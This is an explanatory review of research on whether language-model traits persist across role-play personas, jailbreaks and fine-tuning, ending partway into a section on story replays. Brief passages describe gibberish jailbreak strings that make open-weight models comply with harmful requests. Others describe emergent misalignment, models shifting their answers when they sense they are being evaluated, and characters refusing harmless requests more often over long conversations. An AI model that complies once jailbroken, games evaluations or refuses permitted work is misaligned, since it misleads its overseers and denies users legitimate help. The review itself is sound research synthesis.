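# Which language model traits persist across role-play, jailbreaks and fine-tuning: the empirical evidence

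## What it means for a trait to persist across personas

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The same network can answer a question as a polite assistant and then, after a one-sentence instruction, as a pirate or a villain. Researchers call such a character a persona: a speaker with recognisable traits, values and manner. A trait is a measurable tendency to behave or answer in a certain way, such as caution or a readiness to refuse dangerous requests. Some traits clearly come with the character, but others may come from the network and appear whichever character is speaking. Researchers are running a growing number of experiments to tell the two apart.

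Whether a trait persists matters to anyone who tests a model in one role and relies on it in another. A safety test of the assistant persona applies to a villain the model plays only if the tested trait carries over. Social scientists face a related problem when they ask a model to answer surveys as a retiree or a rural voter, because the model's own leanings may bias every simulated respondent's answers.

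### From text prediction to a default persona

Developers build a chat model in two stages. The first, pre-training, produces a base model by training a network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. Predicting text well requires some grasp of who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue this story plausibly, a network has to represent what each of them believes and wants. Because the training text contains a vast number of speakers, a base model can continue text in just as many voices, but it has no voice of its own.

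A base model can already serve as a rough assistant. The developer formats a document as a dialogue, writes the request as the user's lines, and has the model fill in the lines of a character named Assistant. Post-training, the second stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters (the stored numbers that determine its output) over many such dialogues, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less so. The Assistant then becomes the default persona, the character the model plays when the prompt names no other.

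Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, propose a hypothesis called the persona selection model. In this hypothesis, pre-training leaves the network with a probability distribution over personas, including many candidate versions of the Assistant, some helpful, some rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then acts as evidence, adding weight to candidates who would have given the trained reply and reducing the weight of the rest. The result is still a distribution, which the conversation can shift further, so the hypothesis does not imply that the Assistant is one coherent character in all contexts, or that a model always stays in character. It would explain, among other things, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. Anthropic's shorter summary for general readers, *The persona selection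 model*, lists two doubts: whether post-training also creates goals that belong to no persona, and whether the hypothesis will still fit once post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

If personas fully explain a model's behavior, there is no particular reason for a trait that post-training gave the Assistant to appear when the model plays a very different character. A trait that appeared in every character would need another source. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it simulates characters and has no aims. They also allow for small additions to the simulator, such as a trained filter against sexual content. Such a filter would apply to every character, so a trait's persistence across personas would not, on its own, be evidence that the network has aims of its own.

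### Four ways of putting a trait under pressure

The simplest way to change a model's persona is to assign it a character in the prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this for 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, with five differently worded prompts for each.

A jailbreak is also text, but it is written to get an output that developers trained the model to refuse. Many jailbreaks use a persona, but others do not. For example, automated search can find near-gibberish strings that make an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues think such a string impairs the network's portrayal of the Assistant, much as alcohol impairs a person's behavior, and doubt that it makes the Assistant a more willing character. If they are right, a jailbreak can succeed without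 a different persona taking over, so experimenters studying personas have to check whether one has.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This changes the model's parameters, so the effect lasts into later conversations without special instructions in the prompt.

The remaining method, steering, acts on the network while it runs. As the network processes text, each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every piece of that text. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and researchers look for directions in that space along which some property of the output varies. To find a direction for rudeness, they would take the average activations for rude answers and subtract the average for polite answers. A new answer's position along this direction can then be used to measure its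 rudeness, but this shows only a correlation. To test for a causal effect, researchers steer the network by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it writes, then check whether the answers become ruder. Lu and colleagues applied the same subtraction to whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the name "Assistant Axis" to the direction that separates the default Assistant from the average of the other characters.

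### Four senses of persistence

T(m, p) is the average score of model m on some trait while it speaks as persona p. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) contains a closely related formula, in which a scoring function rates each answer and the ratings are averaged over the answers a model would give to one situation under one prompt. Averaging again over many situations gives T. Each persona should be tested on the same situations, because behaviour depends on both. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics that stay the same across one speaker's documents, so a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona. If an experimenter asked a pirate persona only about spreadsheets and a villain persona only about bereavement, any difference in their scores could come from the questions rather than the personas.

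The claim that a trait "persists" can then mean several things.

In the strictest sense, a trait persists if it has a *fixed level*, meaning that a given model's highest and lowest T across all personas differ by less than a tolerance stated beforehand. A trait that meets this condition under every persona tested is a cross-persona invariant. The tolerance has to exceed the measurement noise, which varies widely between models. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models fill in the same questionnaire on symptoms of ADHD, an attention disorder, in 50 separate runs with no persona. On a scale from 0 to 36, the standard deviation was 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.28 for DeepSeek V3.2. A three-point difference between two single runs would therefore be notable for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but unremarkable for DeepSeek V3.2.

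*Relative persistence* is a weaker condition, requiring only that the models keep the same order across personas, even if the level of the trait varies widely. If model A is more cautious than model B as an assistant, it is also more cautious as a villain. People mean something similar when they call a friend calm. She may shout at a football match, but less than the others do. A stable order is stronger evidence when it holds across more models. If the order in each persona were random, two models would still keep the same order across three personas one time in four.

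A *bound* is a value b that the trait score T(m, p) never falls below, or never rises above, whatever the persona. A bound is only informative if b lies inside the scale, since every score falls between the ends of the scale anyway. If b is a lower bound, one persona scoring below it refutes the claim, but a hundred scoring above it don't confirm the claim, because an untested persona could still score below b.

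In the last sense, a trait persists if it has a *shared internal representation*, meaning that the same direction in the activations represents it under every persona. Activations along this direction then track the trait whether the model is playing a pirate or an assistant, and steering along it changes the trait in both. The mechanism that sets the trait's level persists, but the level itself can vary by any amount. A model could have such a mechanism for cruelty and be cruel in one role but kind in all the others.

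### An invented example

The following scores are invented. Suppose that two models take a test of caution, from 0 to 100, under three personas.

| | Assistant | Pirate | Villain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 20 | 53.3 |
| Model B | 70 | 50 | 10 | 43.3 |
| Average | 75 | 55 | 15 | 48.3 |

Neither model has a fixed level of caution, since each one's score drops by 60 points between the assistant and villain personas. Model A scores ten points higher than B in all three personas, so their order stays the same. A's lowest score is 20, but three personas are far too few to establish 20 as a lower bound. The scores don't measure internal representation, which can be determined only by examining the activations.

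Many studies summarise data like these by dividing up the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their overall mean. The two model averages each lie 5 points from the mean of 48.3, which gives 5² = 25. The three persona averages lie much further out and give about 622. The identity of the model therefore explains 25 of the total 647, or about 4%. Relative persistence is still perfect in these data, so a low percentage does not show that the model hardly matters or that nothing persists.

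The share of variance explained by model identity also depends on which personas and models are in the sample. Without the villain, the share rises from 4% to 20%, though neither model has changed its behaviour. Keeping the villain and adding a third invented model with scores of 100, 80 and 40 also raises it to 20%. A large share doesn't prove persistence either. If invented model D scores 90, 80 and 20, and invented model E scores 30, 20 and 30, model identity explains 41% of the variance, yet D scores higher than E in the first two personas and lower as the villain.

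Real studies show the same ambiguity. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues assigned models personas with low, moderate and high levels of ADHD symptoms, and found that the persona explained 92.3% of the variance in the models' self-reports, while the choice of model explained 0.3%. The models' average scores still differed, ranging from 15.7 for Claude to 22.1 for GPT OSS under the moderate persona, and from 25.8 for Llama to 31.3 for Gemini under the high persona. The lowest and highest scorers changed between these two personas, which is evidence against a stable order. The statistical method could not have picked up such a change as a model effect, because it gives each model a single offset for all personas and leaves the rest in the residual.

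*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial and open models under each of five prompts (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and had the models judge one another's answers against a written set of values. Persona explained 79% of the variance in the resulting scores and the model explained the other 21%, which Chang and colleagues read as a sign of dispositions that persist across prompts. They may be right, but the two shares add up to 100%, which leaves no separate share for models reacting differently to the same persona. The 21% is compatible with the ranking of the models staying the same under every persona or sometimes reversing.

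*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) shows most clearly how much the sample can matter. Roytburg and Ippolito simulated a social network of agents running on open-weight models of 20 to 32 billion parameters, and rotated the personas so that each one ran on different models. They measured how many comments an agent's posts attracted, which is a reaction to a trait rather than a trait itself. The model behind an agent explained 10.2% of the variance when the simulation used two models and 31.7% when it used four. The two-model figure rose to 25.2% when they left out all runs with Mistral's Magistral-Small, and fell to 2.3% when they left out those with GLM-4. A variance share applies only to a particular set of models and personas, and readers also need the underlying scores to judge whether a trait persists.

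### What a claim of persistence has to survive

All four senses require the same five checks: whether the model really adopted the persona, whether the trait is actually an ability or a known fact, whether the experimenters compared other models, whether they used varied enough personas, and whether they validated the judge.

A study of persistence first needs to check that the model adopted the persona, because a trait will look stable if the model ignored the instruction. Lu and colleagues noticed that models given a role close to the Assistant, such as lawyer, typically took it on but still introduced themselves as an AI. They had a judge model (a language model that scores the outputs of another) label every answer as full, partial or no role-play, and dropped the answers that did not express the role well enough. That filter suits their purpose but could mislead in a study of refusal.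 The "no role-play" label includes refusals, so if a model playing a villain declines to help with a crime, the filter may remove evidence that refusal persisted. It is safer to test adoption with questions unrelated to the trait. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do something close to this in *ANIMASK*, a study of characters from books and scripts. At five points in each story, they interviewed the character about its knowledge, relationships and traits, using a separate copy of the context so that the interview could not influence the plot.

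Abilities and knowledge also don't count as traits. Knowing the capital of France both as a pirate and as the assistant is not evidence about a model's character. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) makes this distinction by scoring how well a response embodies the role separately from expert reasoning, completion of the procedure and obedience to explicit instructions. Inabilities don't count as traits either. Marks and colleagues attribute a model's failure to count the letters in "strawberry" to the network, which does not know the answer. That sort of failure should appear in any role. Inabilities can also be mistaken for traits. A model that writes cruelty unconvincingly will seem to stay kind across roles when it is only bad at writing villains.

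An experimenter who tests only one model cannot tell whether a trait is particular to that model or whether the test brings it out in all models, and cannot compare how well the trait persists in different models. Experimenters also need to vary the wording of prompts, for similar reasons. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's preference between two answers shifts when one attribute of the persona changes, such as its tolerance for risk. It covered 57 attributes in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair being one model before and after further training, and estimated how much that training had strengthened or weakened each effect. In some pairs, the estimates predicted answers to new questions, but they transferred poorly to new prompts. When the wording changed, new estimates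 predicted answers better than rescaled old ones in all six pairs tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt often harmed the predictions less. A pattern found with one model and one prompt template may well be real but specific to that model and template.

The variety of personas matters most when the claim is that a trait stays at a fixed level. Adding personas can only widen the gap between the highest and lowest scores or leave it unchanged, so a trait can most easily look constant across a few agreeable characters. None of the five prompts in *EigenBench* asks for a cruel or dishonest character. Lu and colleagues' 275 roles include saboteurs, narcissists and several non-human characters, so a constant score across all of them would be much stronger evidence that a trait persists.

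Evidence of persistence also depends on whether the judge rates the text accurately. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had three language models rate the ADHD narratives, and the models agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because the models could share a bias, five psychologists also rated 20 of the narratives without knowing the assigned persona. Agreement between their average ratings and the models' was 0.95, but with only 20 texts this estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.99. Such validation matters especially when personas differ in style. If a judge scores a pirate persona's swagger as recklessness, the results will show a change in caution that didn't occur.

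Questionnaires don't require a judge, but a model's answers may not match its behaviour. With no persona assigned, the models in *Stable Personas* gave themselves an average of 14.7 points for ADHD symptoms, while raters who read their narratives gave them 2.2. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), a study of personality scores before and after post-training, examines this dissociation between self-reports and behaviour. If a model's self-description stayed constant across personas, that would show only that the self-description persists, and the behaviour would still need to be tested separately.

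### When the assigned persona is the stable thing

Much of the literature on "persona stability" tests whether a model keeps up one persona over time or across conversations. Testing persistence in the sense used here requires varying the persona while keeping the model the same. A high stability score can be mistaken for evidence that the model itself is stable, when it is evidence that the model follows instructions well.

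*Stable Personas* mainly studies the assigned character. In its 18-turn conversations, self-reports under the high-symptom persona moved by 0.2 points between turn 6 and turn 18, while raters' scores fell by 3.5 points for the same persona and by 2.4 for the moderate one. The default persona, which raters score low, may have been returning. However, the conversation partner had instructions to stay neutral and ask simple questions, and a dull chat may just offer fewer chances to display symptoms. Testing whether each model drifts towards its own default would help distinguish these explanations, but that means studying the trait beneath the role.

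Zhang and colleagues designed *ANIMASK* to test both whether a character keeps its persona and whether the persona affects what the character does. They check the first by interviewing the character. For the second, they delete the persona from the prompt at each decision with consequences, keep the character's name, location and factual memories, and record what the model does. If the action is as strong without the persona as with it, the persona has made no measurable difference to how hard the character pushed. A judge model that hasn't seen the action then names the range of strengths the persona supports. If the matching action falls outside that range, the model's default has overridden the persona. If it falls inside, the character has acted in keeping with its persona, but the model would have acted with the same strength anyway. A model can therefore pass every test of role-play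 fidelity while its own disposition determines the outcome.

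## Personality, moral and attitude scores under assigned personas

If a model has dispositions of its own, they should show up in its answers to the same questions across many personas. Researchers mostly test this with psychology questionnaires, because they are short, produce numerical scores and come with data on how people answer. The scores vary greatly with the persona. The traits that persist across personas are mostly those the persona's description doesn't specify, including habits that return once a long conversation has weakened the effect of the instructions.

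### How far moral ratings move

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard test in moral psychology, to 15 models from the Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Llama families. The test's 30 items, each rated from 0 to 5, cover concern for harm, fairness, group loyalty, authority and purity. Each model answered as 100 characters, including a Slovenian industrial designer, a Deaf teenager and a prospective music student from a small American town. It rated every item ten times per character, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

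The repetitions let Costa and colleagues separate variation within a persona from variation between personas. For persona p and question q, let μ(p,q) be the average of the ten ratings and σ(p,q) their standard deviation. Averaging σ(p,q) over all personas and questions gives σ̄, which shows how much a model's ratings waver while it plays a single character. "Moral robustness" is the inverse:

R = 1 / σ̄

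For variation between personas, they take the standard deviation of the persona averages μ(p,q) on each question, τ(q). The average of τ(q) over the 30 questions is "moral susceptibility":

S = (1/30) Σ τ(q)

If a model's moral ratings stayed the same across characters, S would be close to zero. It ranged from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a character's rating typically differed from the average character's by two thirds of a point to a full point, depending on the model. The characters were mild, mostly people described by a job, a hobby or a home town, and including tyrants and swindlers would probably have spread the ratings further.

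Personas changed some moral concerns more than others. The models rated authority 2.55 on average without a persona, 4.58 when playing a traditionalist who believes that Christmas belongs only in December, and 1.64 when playing a sceptical statistician. Harm varied less, at 4.20 for the traditionalist and 2.91 for the statistician. Averaged over all 15 models, the standard deviation between personas was 0.55 for fairness and 0.63 for harm, compared with 0.86 for authority, 0.89 for loyalty and 0.98 for purity. Concern for fairness and harm therefore came closest to being a stable trait in these data. However, the models' average ratings for both were already above 4 without a persona, which left little room for any persona to raise them.

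Susceptibility differed between models by a factor of at most 1.6. Robustness differed by a factor of 33, from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and both Grok models to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Model family accounted for 96% of the variance in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and model size had no systematic effect. In rating points, the factor of 33 is the difference between an average variation of 0.3 and one of 0.01. Costa and colleagues ran the models at a low temperature, which makes a model nearly always give its most likely answer, and robustness rises towards infinity as the temperature approaches zero.

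They conclude that post-training determines robustness, because it depends so heavily on the developer, and that pre-training determines susceptibility, because models trained on similar text are similarly susceptible. The data don't establish the conclusion about susceptibility. Model family accounted for 54% of the variance in susceptibility, but they treat this as no effect because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.137). Sorting the 15 models into six groups at random would account for about 36% on average, so a sample this small can neither establish a moderate family effect nor rule one out. The effect of size is just as uncertain, with susceptibility rising by 0.056 for each step up in a model series (p = 0.15). Models could also be similarly susceptible because developers train them to follow instructions in similar ways. Base models would be the natural comparison, but they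 don't reliably play a persona on request, as Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Chameleon's Limit*.

### Different characters, the same answer

Many characters may answer alike even when ratings spread widely on average. Xiao and colleagues call this persona collapse. They looked for it in eight models, four general-purpose and four trained for role-play, most of them open-weight with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,144 characters by combining 26 attributes, such as age, country, political ideology and hobbies. Each character filled in a 44-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), judged 131 moral scenarios and wrote three self-introductions. The researchers also had answers to the personality questionnaire from 2,058 people in the United States.

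One character's 44 answers define a point in a 44-dimensional space, so a population of characters forms a cloud of points. Three measures describe its shape:

- Coverage is the share of human respondents who have a simulated character nearby. For each person j, let r(j) be the distance to that person's k-th nearest human neighbour, and d(j) the distance to the nearest simulated character. Coverage is the fraction of people for whom d(j) ≤ r(j).
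- Uniformity is the Hopkins statistic, H = U / (U + W). U is the total distance from randomly placed points to the nearest character, and W the total distance from randomly chosen characters to their nearest neighbour. Random scatter gives about 0.5. If the characters huddle in clumps, W is small and H approaches 1.
- Complexity estimates in how many independent directions characters differ from those around them. If r(1) to r(k) are the distances from a character to its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is −1 divided by the average of log(r(i)/r(k)) over the first k − 1 of them.

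The human respondents had an H of 0.57 and a complexity of 14.4. Seven of the eight models had an H between 0.65 and 0.91, a complexity between 4.6 and 7.3, and coverage between 16% and 80%. Increasing the number of characters from 50 to 1,100 brought the models hardly any closer to the human pattern.

The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, reached a complexity of 22.3, but it covered only 6% of the human respondents and followed its assigned traits poorly. Differences between characters explained 17% of the variation in linguistic features across its self-introductions. The other 83% was noise between samples from the same character.

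Models that show persona collapse exaggerate the traits their instructions name but lose much of the rest of the description. Xiao and colleagues compared characters assigned a high level of a trait with characters assigned a low level. In the same seven models, the gap was between 4.1 and 13.7 standard deviations, whereas psychologists call a gap of 2 between groups of people huge. The self-introductions mentioned gender 89% of the time but social class only 23%. On the moral scenarios, a character's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers.

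Qwen3-4B gave the same rating for every character on 17 of the 131 moral scenarios. Across all scenarios, it effectively used 1.20 of the five answer options, where 1 means identical answers and 5 means equal use of all five. Xiao and colleagues calculate this figure by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares of each option. The 17 ratings are persistent in the strictest sense, since they stayed fixed, but each is the answer to a single question from one small model.

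The reason for such constant answers is also unclear. CoSER-Llama-8B, a role-play model, chose the middle option for 83.7% of its personality answers and effectively used 1.36 options. On the moral scenarios it effectively used 4.27, more than any other model. A general leaning towards moderate views should have narrowed both sets of answers, so the model may just tend to choose the middle option on one kind of questionnaire. Fine-tuning may have caused this tendency, because the model it was fine-tuned from, Llama-3.1-8B, effectively used 3.36 options on the personality questionnaire. Xiao and colleagues compared the characters with one another and with people, but not with the same model's answers without a persona, so their results cannot show that the characters converge on the model's default.

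### What fills the gaps in a persona

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, come closer to testing the default, because they scored traits that the prompt had not mentioned. They gave five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters 44 one-line personas: two moods, four political positions, six occupations and 32 combinations of Big Five traits. The models answered questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, replied to open questions and held short conversations. For everything except the questionnaires, GPT-4o judged how the writer came across on every trait on the list, such as happy or sad and agreeable or antagonistic, whichever one the prompt had assigned.

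The measure of consistency is entropy. If P(x) is the share of answers that show characteristic x, out of |X| possible characteristics, then

entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log |X|

Entropy is 0 if all of a persona's answers give the same impression and 1 if they divide evenly among the options. Eight happy answers and two sad ones give 0.72. Reusens and colleagues split an answer equally among the options when the judge was unsure, so a persona that never reveals a trait also scores as inconsistent.

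For Llama 3.3 70B, entropy on the assigned traits was 0.07 for mood, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics. Surprisingly, personality was slightly more consistent when the prompt did not assign it, with an entropy of 0.16 to 0.26. When the prompt assigned only an occupation, the model seemed consistently happy, with an entropy of 0.05 for mood. Entropy for politics was at least 0.71 unless the prompt assigned a position, mainly because politics seldom comes up when someone asks about music.

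The models generally came across as happy, conscientious, agreeable and open unless the persona suggested otherwise. Stereotypes also changed some traits that the persona didn't specify. In Qwen 2.5 32B, sad personas seemed more introverted, less conscientious and less open than happy ones, and the economist was the only introvert among the six occupations. A trait that looks like a default under one set of personas may therefore not look like one under another.

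Some default traits are also harder to override than others. The models readily came across as sad when given a sad persona, but they had trouble being consistently antagonistic or careless. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to social desirability, a preference for answers that make a good impression. Part of the explanation could be that the models can't write unpleasant people convincingly. GPT-4o may also label such characters too generously, although its labels agreed reasonably well with human ones on 100 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

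Consistency also depended on the type of task. The models expressed their personas most consistently in questionnaires, essays and posts, and least consistently in conversation, where assigned traits were not significantly more consistent than unassigned ones.

### The same persona in three games

Measuring what a character does provides a further check that doesn't rely on what it writes about itself. For *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three text games with the same rules but different stories, about a disease outbreak, a company computer fault and a jewel theft. In each game, a player works through four stages and can read documents, talk to people, run tests or move to another place. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B played as ten personas with different learning styles, such as one who prefers conversation and one who decides quickly. Each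 persona's description was the same in all three games. With seven scenarios and three trials of each, this made 1,890 sessions.

Wang and colleagues summarised every session in 16 numbers, including the share of actions spent talking and the share of locations visited. Their Behavioral Consistency Index (BCI) measures whether a persona stands out in the same way in each game. For persona p in game g, they take the average b of each feature f and standardise it:

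z(p,f,g) = (b(p,f,g) − μ(f,g)) / σ(f,g)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature within that game. Each persona then has a profile of 16 z-values per game, and its BCI is the average of the three correlations between those profiles:

BCI(p) = (1/3) [corr(game 1, game 2) + corr(game 1, game 3) + corr(game 2, game 3)]

The persona who prefers conversation had the highest average across the three models, +0.44. Shuffling the persona labels at random produced values above +0.33 only 5% of the time. The quick decider scored +0.73 in Llama 3.1 70B and −0.15 in GPT-OSS-120B, so whether a persona carries over depends on the model playing it. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the ten personas from their behaviour in one game and tested it on another. It was right 10.4% of the time, against 10% for guessing. A classifier trained and tested within a single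 game reached 31.9%, so the personas did affect behaviour, but in different ways in different stories.

Concrete wording helped a persona carry over from one game to another. Wang and colleagues rewrote the conversational persona for GPT-4o in abstract language, replacing "conversation" and "discussion" with phrases such as "dialogic sense-making", and its BCI fell from +0.22 to +0.01. The original persona was already inconsistent across games, since its profile correlated at +0.76 between the computer and theft games but at −0.23 between the disease and computer games. A second persona, told to examine every available resource once, gave a clearer result, with its BCI falling from +0.86 to +0.37.

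None of this tests whether the model itself is stable. Standardising a feature subtracts its average across all ten personas in each game, which removes any trait of the model that every persona shares. If a model behaved identically under all ten personas apart from random noise, the classifier would do no better than chance and the BCI would be close to zero, even though the model's own behaviour persisted across personas. A low BCI is evidence that a persona does not transfer, but the model could still have strong dispositions of its own or none.

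The same experiment did find habits that persisted across personas. The game's story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in how much the models read, talked and tested as the persona did. All three models read most in the computer game, talked most in the disease game and tested most in the theft game. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to spend at least 60% of its actions on one activity. The share it spent on that activity still differed between games by 17 to 27 percentage points.

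In two of the three models, more talking in the disease game went with less success, so good play does not fully explain these habits. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned them from how such stories usually go in their training text. Because three models from two developers share the habits, and the habits change with the story, they are better described as a common response to a situation than as the disposition of any one model. The personas only partly alter that response.

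### What returns when a persona fades

If a model's default traits persist under a persona, they should become visible if the persona wears off. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 102-round conversations with seven models, two each from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron families plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the murderous computer HAL 9000 and the boastful hunter Gaston, and each model also held the same conversations without a persona. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life, and others were made up of ordinary requests to an assistant, such as for a shortbread recipe or help with a four-day trip to Lyon.

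To measure the effect of length, Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut every conversation at ten points, from beginning to end, and put test questions after each cut. They measured the average score T(m, p), with the conversation so far as a third variable. When the model, persona and test questions stay the same, any change in the score therefore comes from the conversation.

The personality test consisted of 44 open interview questions, and a judge model rated the replies on the Big Five. As the conversations went on, the characters' scores moved away from their reference profiles and towards the scores of the same model without a persona, especially in conversations about ordinary tasks. At first, the characters answered more harmful requests than the model without a persona did, but over time their refusal rate rose towards that model's.

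Vocabulary provides a third line of evidence. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a pattern-mining program to find word combinations that distinguish a character's answers from the plain model's, such as "Gaston" with "fights" for the character and "As an AI" for the plain model. By the last round, the characters' patterns had become rarer and the plain model's more frequent, and the program found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start.

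On most measures, the characters went back towards the model's unprompted answers rather than just becoming incoherent. The conversations also stayed well within the models' context windows, so the models still had access to the instruction. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' finding that rated ADHD symptoms fell over 18 turns fits this pattern.

Refusals of harmless requests are an exception to the return to the default. The characters initially refused more of these requests than the plain model did, and they refused even more as the interviews went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first answered a question about staging a massacre for a television show, but refused after 102 rounds.

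The results are good evidence that role-play doesn't remove a model's default behaviour, which can return unprompted. They are weaker evidence that each model has its own disposition. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared each character with the default of the model playing it, but many chat models sound alike, so Gemma playing Gaston may be drifting towards a manner that Qwen shares. Measuring whether it ends up closer to Gemma's default than to Qwen's would show whether the drift is specific to Gemma.

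The requests themselves could also have prompted the change. Someone who asks for a recipe is treating the model as an assistant. The characters faded more slowly in interviews that addressed them as characters, even when the conversations were equally long. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the persona's description is diluted as the conversation grows. In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, each routine request would also be evidence that the model is playing the Assistant. Under either explanation, the Assistant need only be a character that post-training has made very likely, rather than something more permanent. Larger models held their personas better, but the fading was still significant in the largest models tested.

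### The dispute over personality tests

A questionnaire score is a useful measure of personality if it stays about the same when the wording changes slightly and predicts how the person behaves elsewhere. Critics doubt that language models' scores do either. Reusens and colleagues report that *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models changed their answers to a political test when the questions were paraphrased. *You Don't Need a Personality Test to Know These Models Are Unreliable* (Shu et al., 2024) found similar inconsistency. Giving the models a persona did not make them more consistent overall, although it helped on dimensions relevant to that persona.

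According to the same review, Salecha and colleagues (2024) found that models shifted towards socially desirable answers on Big Five surveys when they could infer that they were being evaluated. An agreeable score could therefore also result from the model recognising a personality test.

Defenders of the tests reply that reliability depends on the model. Serapio-García and colleagues, in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), found that scores were more reliable and valid in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions, and Reusens and colleagues also found the larger Llama models more consistent. These findings answer the complaint about erratic scores, but they don't establish what the scores measure, because a capable model can reliably fill in a form the way an agreeable person would, as it is told to do in a role-play experiment.

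Self-reports may still not match behaviour, as Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found for ADHD symptoms. Researchers have usually responded by changing how they measure traits. Luz de Araujo and colleagues replaced the tick-boxes with interviews, Reusens and colleagues added essays and conversations, and Wang and colleagues logged actions. Interviews and essays again depend on a judge's scoring, which may be unreliable. In a check of 50 interview answers, the judge model and a human rater gave exactly the same personality score 62% of the time and came within one point 88% of the time. Interviews also still rely on the character's description of itself. Logged actions avoid both problems, but they come from a narrow set of games, and an action such as reading a document is weak evidence of conscientiousness.

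The objections weaken findings of constant answers much more than findings of change. The large shifts in moral ratings show that a model's answers are not constant, even if the questionnaire measures no real trait. But a model may repeat a rating because it looks respectable or sits in the middle of the scale, so constant answers may not reflect a stable trait.

### The senses of persistence that these results support

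Moral ratings did not stay fixed across personas in any of the 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested. Assigned personality traits also did not stay fixed in the models that Xiao and colleagues and Reusens and colleagues tested. The only clear case of a fixed level is in 17 moral scenarios on which Qwen3-4B never changed its rating.

We do not yet know whether models keep the same order relative to one another across personas (relative persistence). Susceptibility cannot settle this, because two equally susceptible models could either keep their order or swap places from one persona to the next. Costa and colleagues have published their ratings for each model, persona and question, so anyone can check the order without running a new experiment. The BCI does not address this question because it concerns the stability of a persona across stories.

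Models have difficulty playing antagonistic and careless characters, which hints at a limit on how disagreeable a persona can make them, but Reusens and colleagues did not look for the most extreme persona that models can play. None of the five studies examined activations, so they cannot show whether different characters share an internal representation of a trait.

The evidence best supports a weaker kind of persistence than any of these. Models have default traits that appear where the persona leaves a trait unspecified and no stereotype supplies it. These defaults also partly return as the persona fades over a long conversation, and can do so even when they were absent from the character's first answer.

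## What the model contributes to decisions made in character

The defaults described so far apply where a persona gives no guidance. A harder case is when the persona favours one action and the model would otherwise choose another. To find out which action the model takes in such cases, Zhang and colleagues reran each important decision in the *ANIMASK* stories, released in September 2026, with the persona deleted.

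### From a frozen story to a replay

The experiment uses 20 English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese scripts for short dramas. Each has characters with conflicting goals who have already made choices with consequences. Zhang and colleagues ran five tests for memorisation, such as prompting the models for the exact next words of a passage, and found no sign of it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which plays none of the main characters, cut off each story at roughly 50 to 70% of its length. From the part before the cut, it wrote a description of the world and a persona for each main character. Each persona covered the character's traits, manner of speaking, typical reactions, relationships, secrets, missing skills, memories and goals. The models playing the characters never saw the author's ending, which served as a human reference.

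Six models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus) each replayed every story, for 240 replays in total. In each replay, one model played the whole main cast, while GPT-5.6 Sol decided who acted next, what each action led to and what the minor characters did. Nothing steered the plot towards an ending. A replay stopped when the central tension was resolved, every goal was settled, two rounds in a row brought no material change, or it ran out of rounds.

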